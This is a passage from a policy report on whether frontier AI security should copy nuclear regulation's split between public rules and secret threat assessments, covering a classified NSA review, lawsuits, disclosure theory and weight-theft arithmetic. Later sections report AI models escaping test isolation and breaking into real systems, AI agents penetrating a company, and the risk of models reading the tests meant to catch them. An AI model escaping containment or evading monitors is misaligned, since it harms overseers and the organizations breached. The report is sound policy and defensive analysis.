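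Outsiders learned of some interventions because they affected customers. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant writing in Tech Policy Press, lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. About 100 organizations had early access to models under unpublished criteria. The government shut down Anthropic's models through an export control order, not Executive Order 14409. A developer thinking of declining a voluntary review therefore knows that officials have other ways to stop a release.

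### Reasons for withholding

The administration has not published a detailed defense of its decision. It did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. People who spoke to The Daily Signal defended the decision by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing.

National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Suppose it consists of 40 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes 25 (both figures are invented). A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. Knowing only the threshold of 25 would help them much less. Publishing the general kinds of task, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, would help honest developers predict whether a model would be reviewed without revealing the tasks themselves. The NRC's public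 rule on attackers takes roughly the same approach.

The same reason is weaker for the framework, which officials did not classify. Changes to its text hardly justify hiding every version, since officials could date each one and participating companies also have to keep up with the changes. Officials might fear that publishing early would make a new and untested process harder to revise. That concern is reasonable for a few months but becomes less convincing the longer they use the process on real models.

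Confidentiality could also encourage companies to take part, as it does in the nuclear industry's peer reviews. But companies would mainly want their test results and trade secrets to stay private. Semafor reported that secrecy about the rules might instead reduce participation, because firms left out of the briefing may not know enough to volunteer.

### What the critics would publish

Most of the critics accept some secrecy. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

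In a letter to the president on September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 27 other organizations made much the same distinction. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked them to disclose its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". Signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Public Citizen and the Project on Government Oversight, both critics of how the NRC set its DBT, also signed.

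The letter warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help them shape the rules and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. It also argued that Congress needs the text to legislate. In a statement quoted in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the group's president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies to banks and argued that outside auditors have to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules more than the review results, since bank regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

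The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed narrow restrictions on information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It wanted officials to publish their criteria and their definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". It would also prefer Congress to write the framework into law. It mainly argued that evaluations exist to build public trust and that secret evaluations cannot build it. People might suspect favoritism when officials approve a model and political punishment when they block one.

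Cato went too far in concluding that a framework raising more questions than it answers is worse than having no framework. The order is mostly about cybersecurity. If a secret review finds that a model can break into hospital systems, and hospitals fix the flaw before the model is released, patients benefit whether or not they trust the process. But secrecy makes it hard to find out whether reviews ever lead to such fixes.

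De Mooy was more concerned with procedure. She pointed out that export-control rules have long set public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations from the thresholds. For AI, she suggested a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, along with secret tests. She acknowledged that computing power alone is a poor measure of risk, because developers can improve a model after its main training with little extra computing power.

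She also wanted to give developers the right to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to restrict it. A developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The public would get annual figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction. These proposals address a gap in the order, which specifies "up to 30 days" but not when the period starts or what happens if officials ask for more time.

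The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order's wording supports the reading that the director does both, though "such a determination" could refer only to setting the threshold. The NRC has a similar double role, which Britain avoids by having a ministry define the threat.

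The federation's remedy is to have federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before cleared officials make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. They do depend on the government, so they could more easily resist pressure from a company than from the Defense Department. The federation would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. These would help a rural hospital find out whether it qualifies, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

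Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and listed questions it leaves open, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an allied government with its own testing program may not know about the restriction, which would make it hard to plan for.

### The lawsuit and 132 pages

On August 7, Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that often challenges the executive branch, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they had accepted and the government's legal authority. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies.

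The group asked for quick treatment because the value of the records was "measured in weeks". New models were already going through the review. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections for GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the government had set up under the same order.

When the agencies did not produce the documents, the group sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. The NSA is not among them, which fits the suit's aim of getting the unclassified framework, not the classified benchmark.

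The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that the group would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases very soon.

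Heavy redactions do not prove that the government is hiding something improper, because the Freedom of Information Act also exempts certain internal deliberations and confidential business information. Drafts sent between officials and companies could contain both. It is harder to call a final framework deliberation, since officials have already decided on it.

The government may also have a weaker legal position than the NRC, because Congress authorized the NRC to withhold Safeguards Information, while Executive Order 14409 doesn't cite a comparable law for the framework. A judge could therefore require the agencies to justify their redactions under the ordinary exemptions, and Protect Democracy could contest those justifications without seeing the redacted text.

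### Reports of a stricter practice

Two reports in December 2026 suggested that the NSA was doing more than the order describes. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that it was not entirely clear why it had kept this quiet.

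VandeHei's claim that models were "rejected" is hard to reconcile with a voluntary system. The order gives the NSA no power to reject a model, so the word might mean that officials advised against a release and the company agreed, or that they threatened to use another power, such as export controls. Just Security expected courts to block any licensing scheme without a basis in statute, but a court can do so only if someone sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason not to sue. VandeHei names neither his sources nor the models, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

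His report also described a dispute over encryption, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

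Reuters gave more detail the next day in a story that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The agency was considering whether to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It might also limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and might demand to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

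The proposed restrictions would go well beyond the order, which covers access to models and does not limit what companies may study. One of the sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as some of EPRI's analysts lost access to their aircraft crash results.

Encryption is also the best case for temporary secrecy, because a published method for breaking a common code could expose banks and hospitals before they could replace it. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The NSA had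 already warned the public and told companies how to upgrade, so people could protect themselves without seeing the mathematics.

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The NSA could answer that it only needs to delay the research until companies switch to the newer standards, but the delay may be short. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of the lead.

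### What a nuclear regulator would have printed

The table compares the AI review with the nuclear layers described at the start of the report. The last column refers mainly to American practice.

| Item | Status in the AI review | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Would a nuclear regulator print it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and with what powers | Public, in the order | Nuclear statutes and regulations | Yes |
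| General description of what triggers a review | In the unreleased framework, apparently in vague terms | The types of attack in 10 CFR 73.1 | Yes |
| Benchmark tasks and exact threshold | Classified | Adversary characteristics document | No |
| Steps and time limits of a review | The order gives a maximum period; the rest is unreleased | Published accounts of how the NRC inspects plants | Yes |
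| Rules for storing models during a review | In the unreleased framework | Rules for handling Safeguards Information | Yes, without the details of a particular site |
| Conditions for getting early access | No published criteria | Conditions for reading restricted documents | Yes |
| Number and results of reviews | Unreported | NRC's annual report to Congress | Yes, as totals |
| Detailed findings about one model | Unreported | A plant's known weaknesses and test results | No |

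The government has kept the benchmark and detailed findings secret, which is consistent with nuclear practice. It departs most from that practice with the framework, because the White House has withheld general rules that the NRC would normally put in a regulation or a public guide. Even Canada, which publishes almost nothing about the attacker, publishes its general rules.

The framework is voluntary, while the NRC's regulations are binding, and US law requires more openness about binding rules. The administration could use this difference to defend its secrecy. But the NRC also publishes much of its nonbinding guidance, partly because companies find it hard to meet expectations they cannot read. That defense is also weaker if officials really have rejected models under a voluntary framework.

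Publishing totals would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. The NRC can report two failed exercises among dozens of plants without making it obvious which plants failed. Suppose officials reviewed four AI models in a year and delayed one. Journalists might quickly identify the developer, which could hurt its business and hint at a dangerous ability before others were ready for it. Officials could reduce both risks by publishing the figure several months later, after the developer had released or abandoned the model.

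## What would a nuclear-style split look like for frontier AI?

Under a nuclear-style split, a government would decide what kind of attacker an AI company must keep away from its model weights. It would publish a general description of that attacker and keep the supporting intelligence secret. Each company would write a restricted security plan, and inspectors with security clearances would test whether the plan works. Executive Order 14409 doesn't set such a requirement.

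Many of the public rules for such a split already exist, but neither the American state laws nor the EU code settles which of RAND's five classes of attacker a company has to defeat. A regulator would first have to decide that, then sort the rest of what governments and companies know about attacks and defenses into public and secret information.

### Deciding what to publish

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while the traditional military warning is that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on government computer security in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each slogan is right. His test compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. As Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, the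 model ranks its factors as high or low, without numbers.

An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains the reasoning with a pit and a camera. If a homeowner digs a pit in the path and covers it with leaves, the first trespasser may well fall in. The others will hear the crash and walk around the pit, and they may tell their friends. A hidden camera can film a hundred trespassers without any of them learning where it is, provided the owner doesn't publish the pictures. So the value of hiding a defense depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share what they learn.

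Computer attackers usually have the advantage because they can easily try thousands of times and share what they learn worldwide in minutes. Defenders can regain some of the benefit of surprise by removing old traps and setting new ones at random. An AI company could do this with decoy files that set off an alarm when opened.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the enemy doesn't have the key. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing its whole cipher system may take years. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design, but the design must remain secure if it is exposed. This suggests relying on secrecy only for things that are easy to change.

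David Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire treated disclosure as revealing every detail, which nobody recommends. His objection is a good reason to apply the test to one kind of information at a time.

Developers' security duties clearly belong in the public rules. A thief gains almost nothing from reading that a company must prevent theft of its weights, and everyone else needs to know who is responsible for what. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to impose such duties by requiring developers to secure the systems they control.

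The class of attacker should be public too, although the arguments are more evenly balanced. Suppose a rule requires a company to stop criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services. If the rule were public, a foreign service would learn that the company might not be ready for an attack by it, but it could probably guess that or find out by trying. People could also see that officials had accepted the risk of theft by foreign states and argue about that decision, as they did when the NRC left airliners out of its DBT.

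Details of attackers' current capabilities are best shared with only a few people at each company. These details include which unknown software flaws a particular group holds this year, whom it is trying to recruit and how long it can stay inside a network before anyone notices. Defenders need this information, but secrecy helps because a group that doesn't know it is being watched will keep using the same methods. Secrecy becomes less useful once companies can see a technique in their own records, as with the distillation campaigns that the NSA described publicly.

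A site's defenses need to be divided further. The general design can be public, including the isolated network, the rule that two people must be present and the limit on outgoing data, so that outside engineers can look for mistakes. The keys, alarm thresholds and decoy locations should stay secret, and the company can change them if they leak. Building layouts and custom hardware are harder to classify, because knowledge of them would help a thief but the company can't replace them quickly. The company should restrict that knowledge and still assume that a capable state will get it.

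Known weaknesses should stay restricted until the company has repaired them, although any other company with the same problem should be warned. The restriction also needs a deadline, or a company could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it. A regulator could extend the deadline for a repair that takes years, but it should have to record why.

Test results are the hardest to sort because they help both outsiders and attackers. Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' security claims are accurate. An independent test would give them one, but attackers would also learn from a failed test that a way in exists. The regulator could wait until the repair is finished, then publish which class of attacker the testers imitated, whether they reached the weights, and whether a second test went better. It could restrict details of the route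 they took for longer.

| Item | Help to attackers if published | Help to defenders and the public if published | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Very low | High | Publish |
| Attacker class | Low | High | Publish, with the class that each kind of model requires |
| Current attacker capabilities | High | High for the companies, lower for others | Restrict, and brief a few people at each company |
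| A site's defenses | Low for a sound general design, high for settings and layout | High for the design, low for the settings | Publish the design, restrict the rest |
| Known weaknesses | High until repaired | High for companies with the same weakness | Restrict, then publish late |
| Test results | High while the route is open, low for the outcome later on | High | Publish the outcome late, restrict the route |

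The people who apply the table will be tempted to restrict too much. Swire's 2001 draft argues that companies with monopoly power and government agencies both tend to hide more than is good for society. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), treats the effects on security and on competition as largely independent questions. An AI regulator could require companies to answer them separately. For example, a company that wants to withhold the design of a custom chip should have to say whether it is worried about theft, competition, or both.

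The draft also contains an objection to the whole idea. Swire doubted that security clearances and classification were generally appropriate for civilian computer security. He was thinking of products such as firewalls and packaged software, which attackers can test repeatedly. He is probably right about those, and an AI company shouldn't rely on hiding which ones it uses. The objection is weaker for intelligence about a particular group of hackers, and for cases where a single success does most of the damage. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so hiding a trap may be worthwhile even if it works only once.

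### A speed limit on stolen weights

An example with invented figures shows how the public and secret parts would work together. A public rule lets no more than 1 gigabyte an hour leave the protected network, and a company's newest model takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A thief who gets past every other defense would need 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, to copy the model.

Whether 83 days is enough depends on how long the thief can keep copying before anyone notices. Officials estimate that time from real intrusions, so the estimate is in a restricted document.

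| Secret estimate of time unnoticed | What the thief has copied by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1,440 gigabytes, or 72 percent | Pass |
| 120 days | Everything, with about 37 days to spare | Fail |

If officials raise the estimate from 60 days to 120, the company fails, although neither its network nor the public rule has changed, as in the earlier alarm example when officials assumed better cutting tools. The company could pass again by lowering the limit to just under 0.69 gigabytes an hour (2,000 gigabytes divided by 2,880 hours), or by improving its monitoring to catch the thief sooner.

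If the regulator fixed this by lowering the public limit from 1 gigabyte to 0.69, anyone who knew the size of the model could work out the secret figure of 120 days. The public rule should therefore set a minimum that seldom changes, and the stricter figure should go into the company's restricted plan.

A regulator would also have to specify how much risk it accepted and whether the 60-day "estimate" meant the longest a thief could plausibly stay hidden or only the average. If 60 days is the longest, the company passes comfortably, because copying the model takes 83 days. If 60 days is the average, and the company has the same small chance of noticing the thief on any given day, the chance that the thief lasts the full 83 days is e^(−83.3/60), or about 25 percent. With an average of 120 days, it is about 50 percent. To push the risk below 5 percent with the 60-day average, the copying would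 have to take about 180 days, which means a limit of roughly 0.46 gigabytes an hour.

Outsiders could find other faults in the rule without seeing the estimate:

- A thief could store each number in the model less precisely. If that halved the file and the copy still worked well, the theft would take 42 days and the company would fail even the 60-day test.
- If the company kept the model on 20 separate networks, each with its own limit, a thief inside all of them could take a twentieth from each and finish in 100 hours.
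- A smaller model of 200 gigabytes would be gone in a little over 8 days.

These objections suggest that the public rule should set a minimum time for copying the smallest useful version of the model, counting every exit. A fixed speed limit is easier to check, but it protects large models much better than small ones.

The limit would also interfere with ordinary business. A company that sends customers 10 million answers an hour, at 2 kilobytes each, sends out 20 gigabytes an hour. The limit would work better on a research network that holds an unreleased model than on systems that serve the public. On those systems, the company would have to check that outgoing data consists of answers.

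### The nearest proposals

The closest match in Congress is the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, H.R. 3919, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House in June 2025. It would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. The playbook would identify weak points in data centers and at developers, and the components and insights that would most help a thief.

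The House bill separates information much as the sorting table does. General guidelines and best practices would be unclassified, while detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex. The NSA's final report to Congress, due 270 days after enactment, would have to include a public version and an unclassified version for people who need it, including people in industry. It could also have a classified annex.

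The industry version would be the hardest to manage. It could contain details that the NSA doesn't want on the internet, but the bill doesn't create a legal category like Safeguards Information to protect them or a penalty for passing them on. Once hundreds of employees at several companies had the document, the NSA would have to assume that foreign governments had it too.

In November 2025, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. It keeps the public version, the industry version and the optional classified annex, and allows a year for the final report. It also covers sabotage and the wider supply chain, and would have the NSA prepare classified material for briefing service providers. A cloud company that stores another firm's weights could therefore learn about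 a threat that the public guidance leaves out.

The House bill, H.R. 3919, would have the NSA identify any level of security that companies could reach only with substantial government involvement. Nuclear regulators face the same question when they decide which attackers are too strong for private guards. The bill would also have the NSA describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. This part of the bill asks for an analysis and expressly rules out being used to authorize regulation. The Senate version omits this part.

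Neither bill would require companies to do anything. The NSA would produce something like a threat assessment and a set of guides, but companies would not have to defend against a specified attacker, submit a security plan for officials to approve or have their security tested. They would probably read the guidance carefully, since it would come from people who see the intelligence, but a company that found the measures too slow or expensive could ignore them.

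The House bill also exempts the NSA's consultations from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings. Developers could hardly discuss their weak points in public, so some exemption makes sense. But the same private meetings could also cover how strong an attacker the guidance should assume, and the nuclear industry's early say over the DBT was on that same question.

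Other proposals would give the government a larger role. *After Mythos*, a playbook from the think tank IAPS, would extend the NSA's existing threat-detection partnerships with industry to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights, with voluntary participation. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, November 30, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision.

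Kelly went further than his earlier bill in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which he released on November 17, according to Targeted News Service. His plan borrows openly from nuclear regulation. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

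Kelly bases the levels on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. Such categories grade how much harm could follow if something went wrong, but they don't describe who might attack. A regulator would need both kinds of information, since a hazard level can show that a model deserves strong protection but not whether a given security measure would stop the likely attackers. Nuclear security already uses both. The category of the material determines how strict the rules are, and the DBT describes the attacker.

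The framework doesn't specify which parts would stay secret. Publishing the hazard levels and general safeguards would fit the table well. The examiners' findings would need the same delayed release as other test results, which would mean adding a rule to Kelly's plan.

### Where the nuclear comparison strains

A nuclear site can check for theft by counting its uranium, but an AI company may have no sign that anyone has copied its weights. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, made a similar objection to Swire in 2004. He thought physical and computer security were completely different because people know whether someone has stolen their chair, but may not know whether someone has broken into their computer.

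That goes too far, because both kinds of site can try to stop the thief on the way out, which is the purpose of the limit on outgoing data. Testers could also plant a dummy file the size of a real model and try to remove it, much as mock attackers go after a target set. But if the thief gets away, police may recover stolen uranium, while nobody can recover every copy of a file. A year without a known theft is therefore also weak evidence of good security.

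Most of an AI company's defenses are software, much of which other companies also use. An attacker can buy a copy and practice on it at home, which is impossible with a guard force. One flaw may also expose every company that runs the product, though the supplier can send them all a fix in a day. For software, Kerckhoffs's principle is a better guide than the nuclear habit of restricting everything about a site.

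Attack methods also change quickly, and an AI system that finds software flaws could make a months-old threat estimate useless. This favors the split, because officials could update the restricted estimate every few months, or whenever a new model shows a large jump in hacking ability, without changing the public rule. The harder problem is that companies can't rebuild that quickly. A new estimate may take a week to write, but a secure building or a special chip takes years, so the public rule would have to require some protection well before intelligence shows a need for it.

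Congress could be even slower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a survey of the bills before Congress on December 4, criticizes one bill because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The NRC can enter a plant and demand repairs because the owner needs its permission to operate. No AI company needs a comparable license in the United States, but three bills could give inspectors the access they need. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, and both it and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to do the checking. However, these bills are written to test how dangerous a model is, so they might not require anyone to inspect a company's security.

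Inspections could also make model weights easier to steal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nuclear inspectors leave plutonium at the site they inspect. Storing weights on a government server would give spies another copy to steal, so it would usually be safer for inspectors to work at the company.

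Until Congress acts, the government could offer companies the classified threat briefings they want in return for inspections. This would work only with companies that value the briefings more than their privacy. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could check security too if their terms covered it and they had the necessary clearances.

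Weak security abroad is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. Each nuclear site holds its own material, so a weak site in one country doesn't expose the fuel in another. But copies of a model are identical, so a thief can choose the least protected one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company keeps copies at five sites, each with an independent 98 percent chance of stopping a given operation. The chance that all five would stop it is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. A strict American DBT would do little to protect a model's weights if a copy sat in a poorly protected data center abroad.

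Nuclear trade offers a partial solution. Before a company stores model weights in another country, governments could ask for assurances like those that nuclear exporters require. They would first need to agree on a public standard, and RAND's security levels are a plausible starting point.

Clearing staff would be harder, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers who might not qualify for an American clearance. Most of them wouldn't need one, since an engineer can build a slower connection without being told why the government wants it, although they may be able to infer part of the reason from the new speed.

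Nuclear regulation offers the least precedent for threats that come from the model itself, because uranium can't act to escape. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face.

Nuclear rules do at least cover insiders, and a company could treat its model as one. It could deny the model access to its own weights and to the alarm settings, and have a separate system monitor it. But some of the usual protections would work badly. A company can't run a background check on a model. It also can't rely on a two-person rule that pairs two copies of the same model, since whatever leads one to break the rule may lead the other to do the same.

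Secrecy rules would have to cover AI models as well as people. If a company's AI agents write code for its security system, they may read the security plan, including the tests meant to catch them, much as the guards at Y-12 received their test in advance. The company would need to decide which of its models need access to secret details.

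## What would the split cost AI in scrutiny and learning, and what could lower the cost?

The split would reduce scrutiny only a little if it restricted only documents that outsiders already never see. Scrutiny would fall much more if the restrictions also covered faults that outsiders find themselves, as they did several times in 2026.

### Who finds the faults now

*Anthropic Leaked Its Own Secret. Markets Flinched* (stephenvantran.pages.dev, 2026) reports that on March 26, Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog in a publicly accessible data store. One was a draft post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. Fortune (2026) first reported the model's existence. In April, members of an online forum reportedly got access to Mythos, which Anthropic had offered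 only to selected users. One expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that this required only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess.

In November, researchers at the firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own computers. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers had made public, while many of those reported privately still had no fix. Publicity may have led suppliers to fix the flaws faster, or the researchers may have waited for fixes before publishing, as researchers often do.

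Some faults can be found only from inside a company, and the company can still miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gotten into real organizations' systems. No outsider could have searched those records. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that this first review missed a fourth incident, which the company found when it scanned about 481 million transcripts.

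### The Cathedral intrusion

The most instructive case became public on October 26. Four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, had founded a security startup called Cathedral a few months earlier. They ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under a company program that authorizes outsiders to test them and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the agents, within that time, found ways into the sales, HR and IT systems through software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models.

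Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems. It said the startup had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both timings can be right if Cathedral counts only the search that worked. Anthropic also said its monitors had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It said the researchers reached some contact and account details but no customer conversations, source code or model weights.

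The two sides also disagree about what the test means and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the test's implications for national security and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic each had something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and investors value it at $1.4 billion, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut.

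The Washington Post therefore asked a third person, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to read the draft. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that managing outside software is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better. His view appears in a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

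The intrusion is little evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights, because the agents never got near them. It may be better evidence of how well Anthropic protects the techniques behind its models, which employees could have discussed in the Slack messages. Outsiders can't tell whether the messages contained anything valuable.

In one respect, the public account already resembles the split in nuclear regulation. The suppliers and the flaws have not been named, and Anthropic disabled the affected software until its makers confirmed a fix. Even so, other developers learned to check the office software they buy.

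### Who would lose access

Cathedral needed no secret document to get in. If the government restricted only intelligence and companies' own security plans, the startup could have run the same test and given the same account of it. But under a rule that covered every description of a weakness, whoever wrote it, Stamos might have needed a clearance to read Cathedral's draft, and the Post would have struggled to find anyone who could check it. The NRC went that far when it restricted aircraft studies that the nuclear industry's own researchers had written.

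Employees would have a similar problem. Almost any specific complaint about security describes a weakness, so an employee who took such a complaint to a reporter, or even to a lawyer without clearance, could be breaking the rule.

Small developers would mainly lose time. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that teams left out of the early release of Mythos could only wait. A small company that can't afford staff with security clearances would also have to wait for threat briefings.

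Staff who can't get a clearance would lose access even inside the largest companies. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten engineers review a design, and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If four of them are foreigners who aren't allowed to see the design, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. The company could replace the four, but people who know its systems that well are scarce.

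In June the US administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, KIRO 7 reported. That directive covered use of the models, not access to security documents, and a rule for those documents could be much narrower. But it suggests that officials under pressure may restrict access by nationality before considering who needs the information.

Allied governments provide a second opinion that would be hard to replace. The Next Web (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model it had tested before. Britain would probably keep much of its access under a split because it already exchanges intelligence with the United States. A country with no such arrangement could be asked to host a data center holding American model weights without being told which attacker its guards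 should expect.

### Would restriction make companies share more?

Developers already publish a fair amount about their own models' misbehavior. OpenAI introduced a framework in September for reporting such incidents and disclosed six more (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment. The lessons are often ordinary. In Anthropic's four incidents, for example, staff had told the models they had no internet access when they did. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent failures, and that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. Warning rivals to check that a test computer is really offline would not help a thief.

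Information about theft and spying is harder to share. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The last three practices advise companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. But the document defines an incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, so it doesn't cover a hacker copying the weights.

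The White House is working on a broader system for reporting breaches. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a channel for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). That week, the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

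*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force and the six companies in its program agreed in December to communicate through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separate channels. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to tell each other about flaws and threats. The Forum is a sensible place to pass on a warning, but learning depends on whether warnings also get back to the companies. The nuclear industry complained that information flowed mainly to the regulator, and a system that only informs officials would have the same problem.

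A rule restricting details could encourage sharing. A company may hesitate to describe a break-in to its rivals if the description could end up in a lawsuit, a newspaper or a competitor's sales pitch. It would have less to fear if the law protected what it shared. Intelligence agencies would also be more willing to share warnings if they could expect them to stay within a small group.

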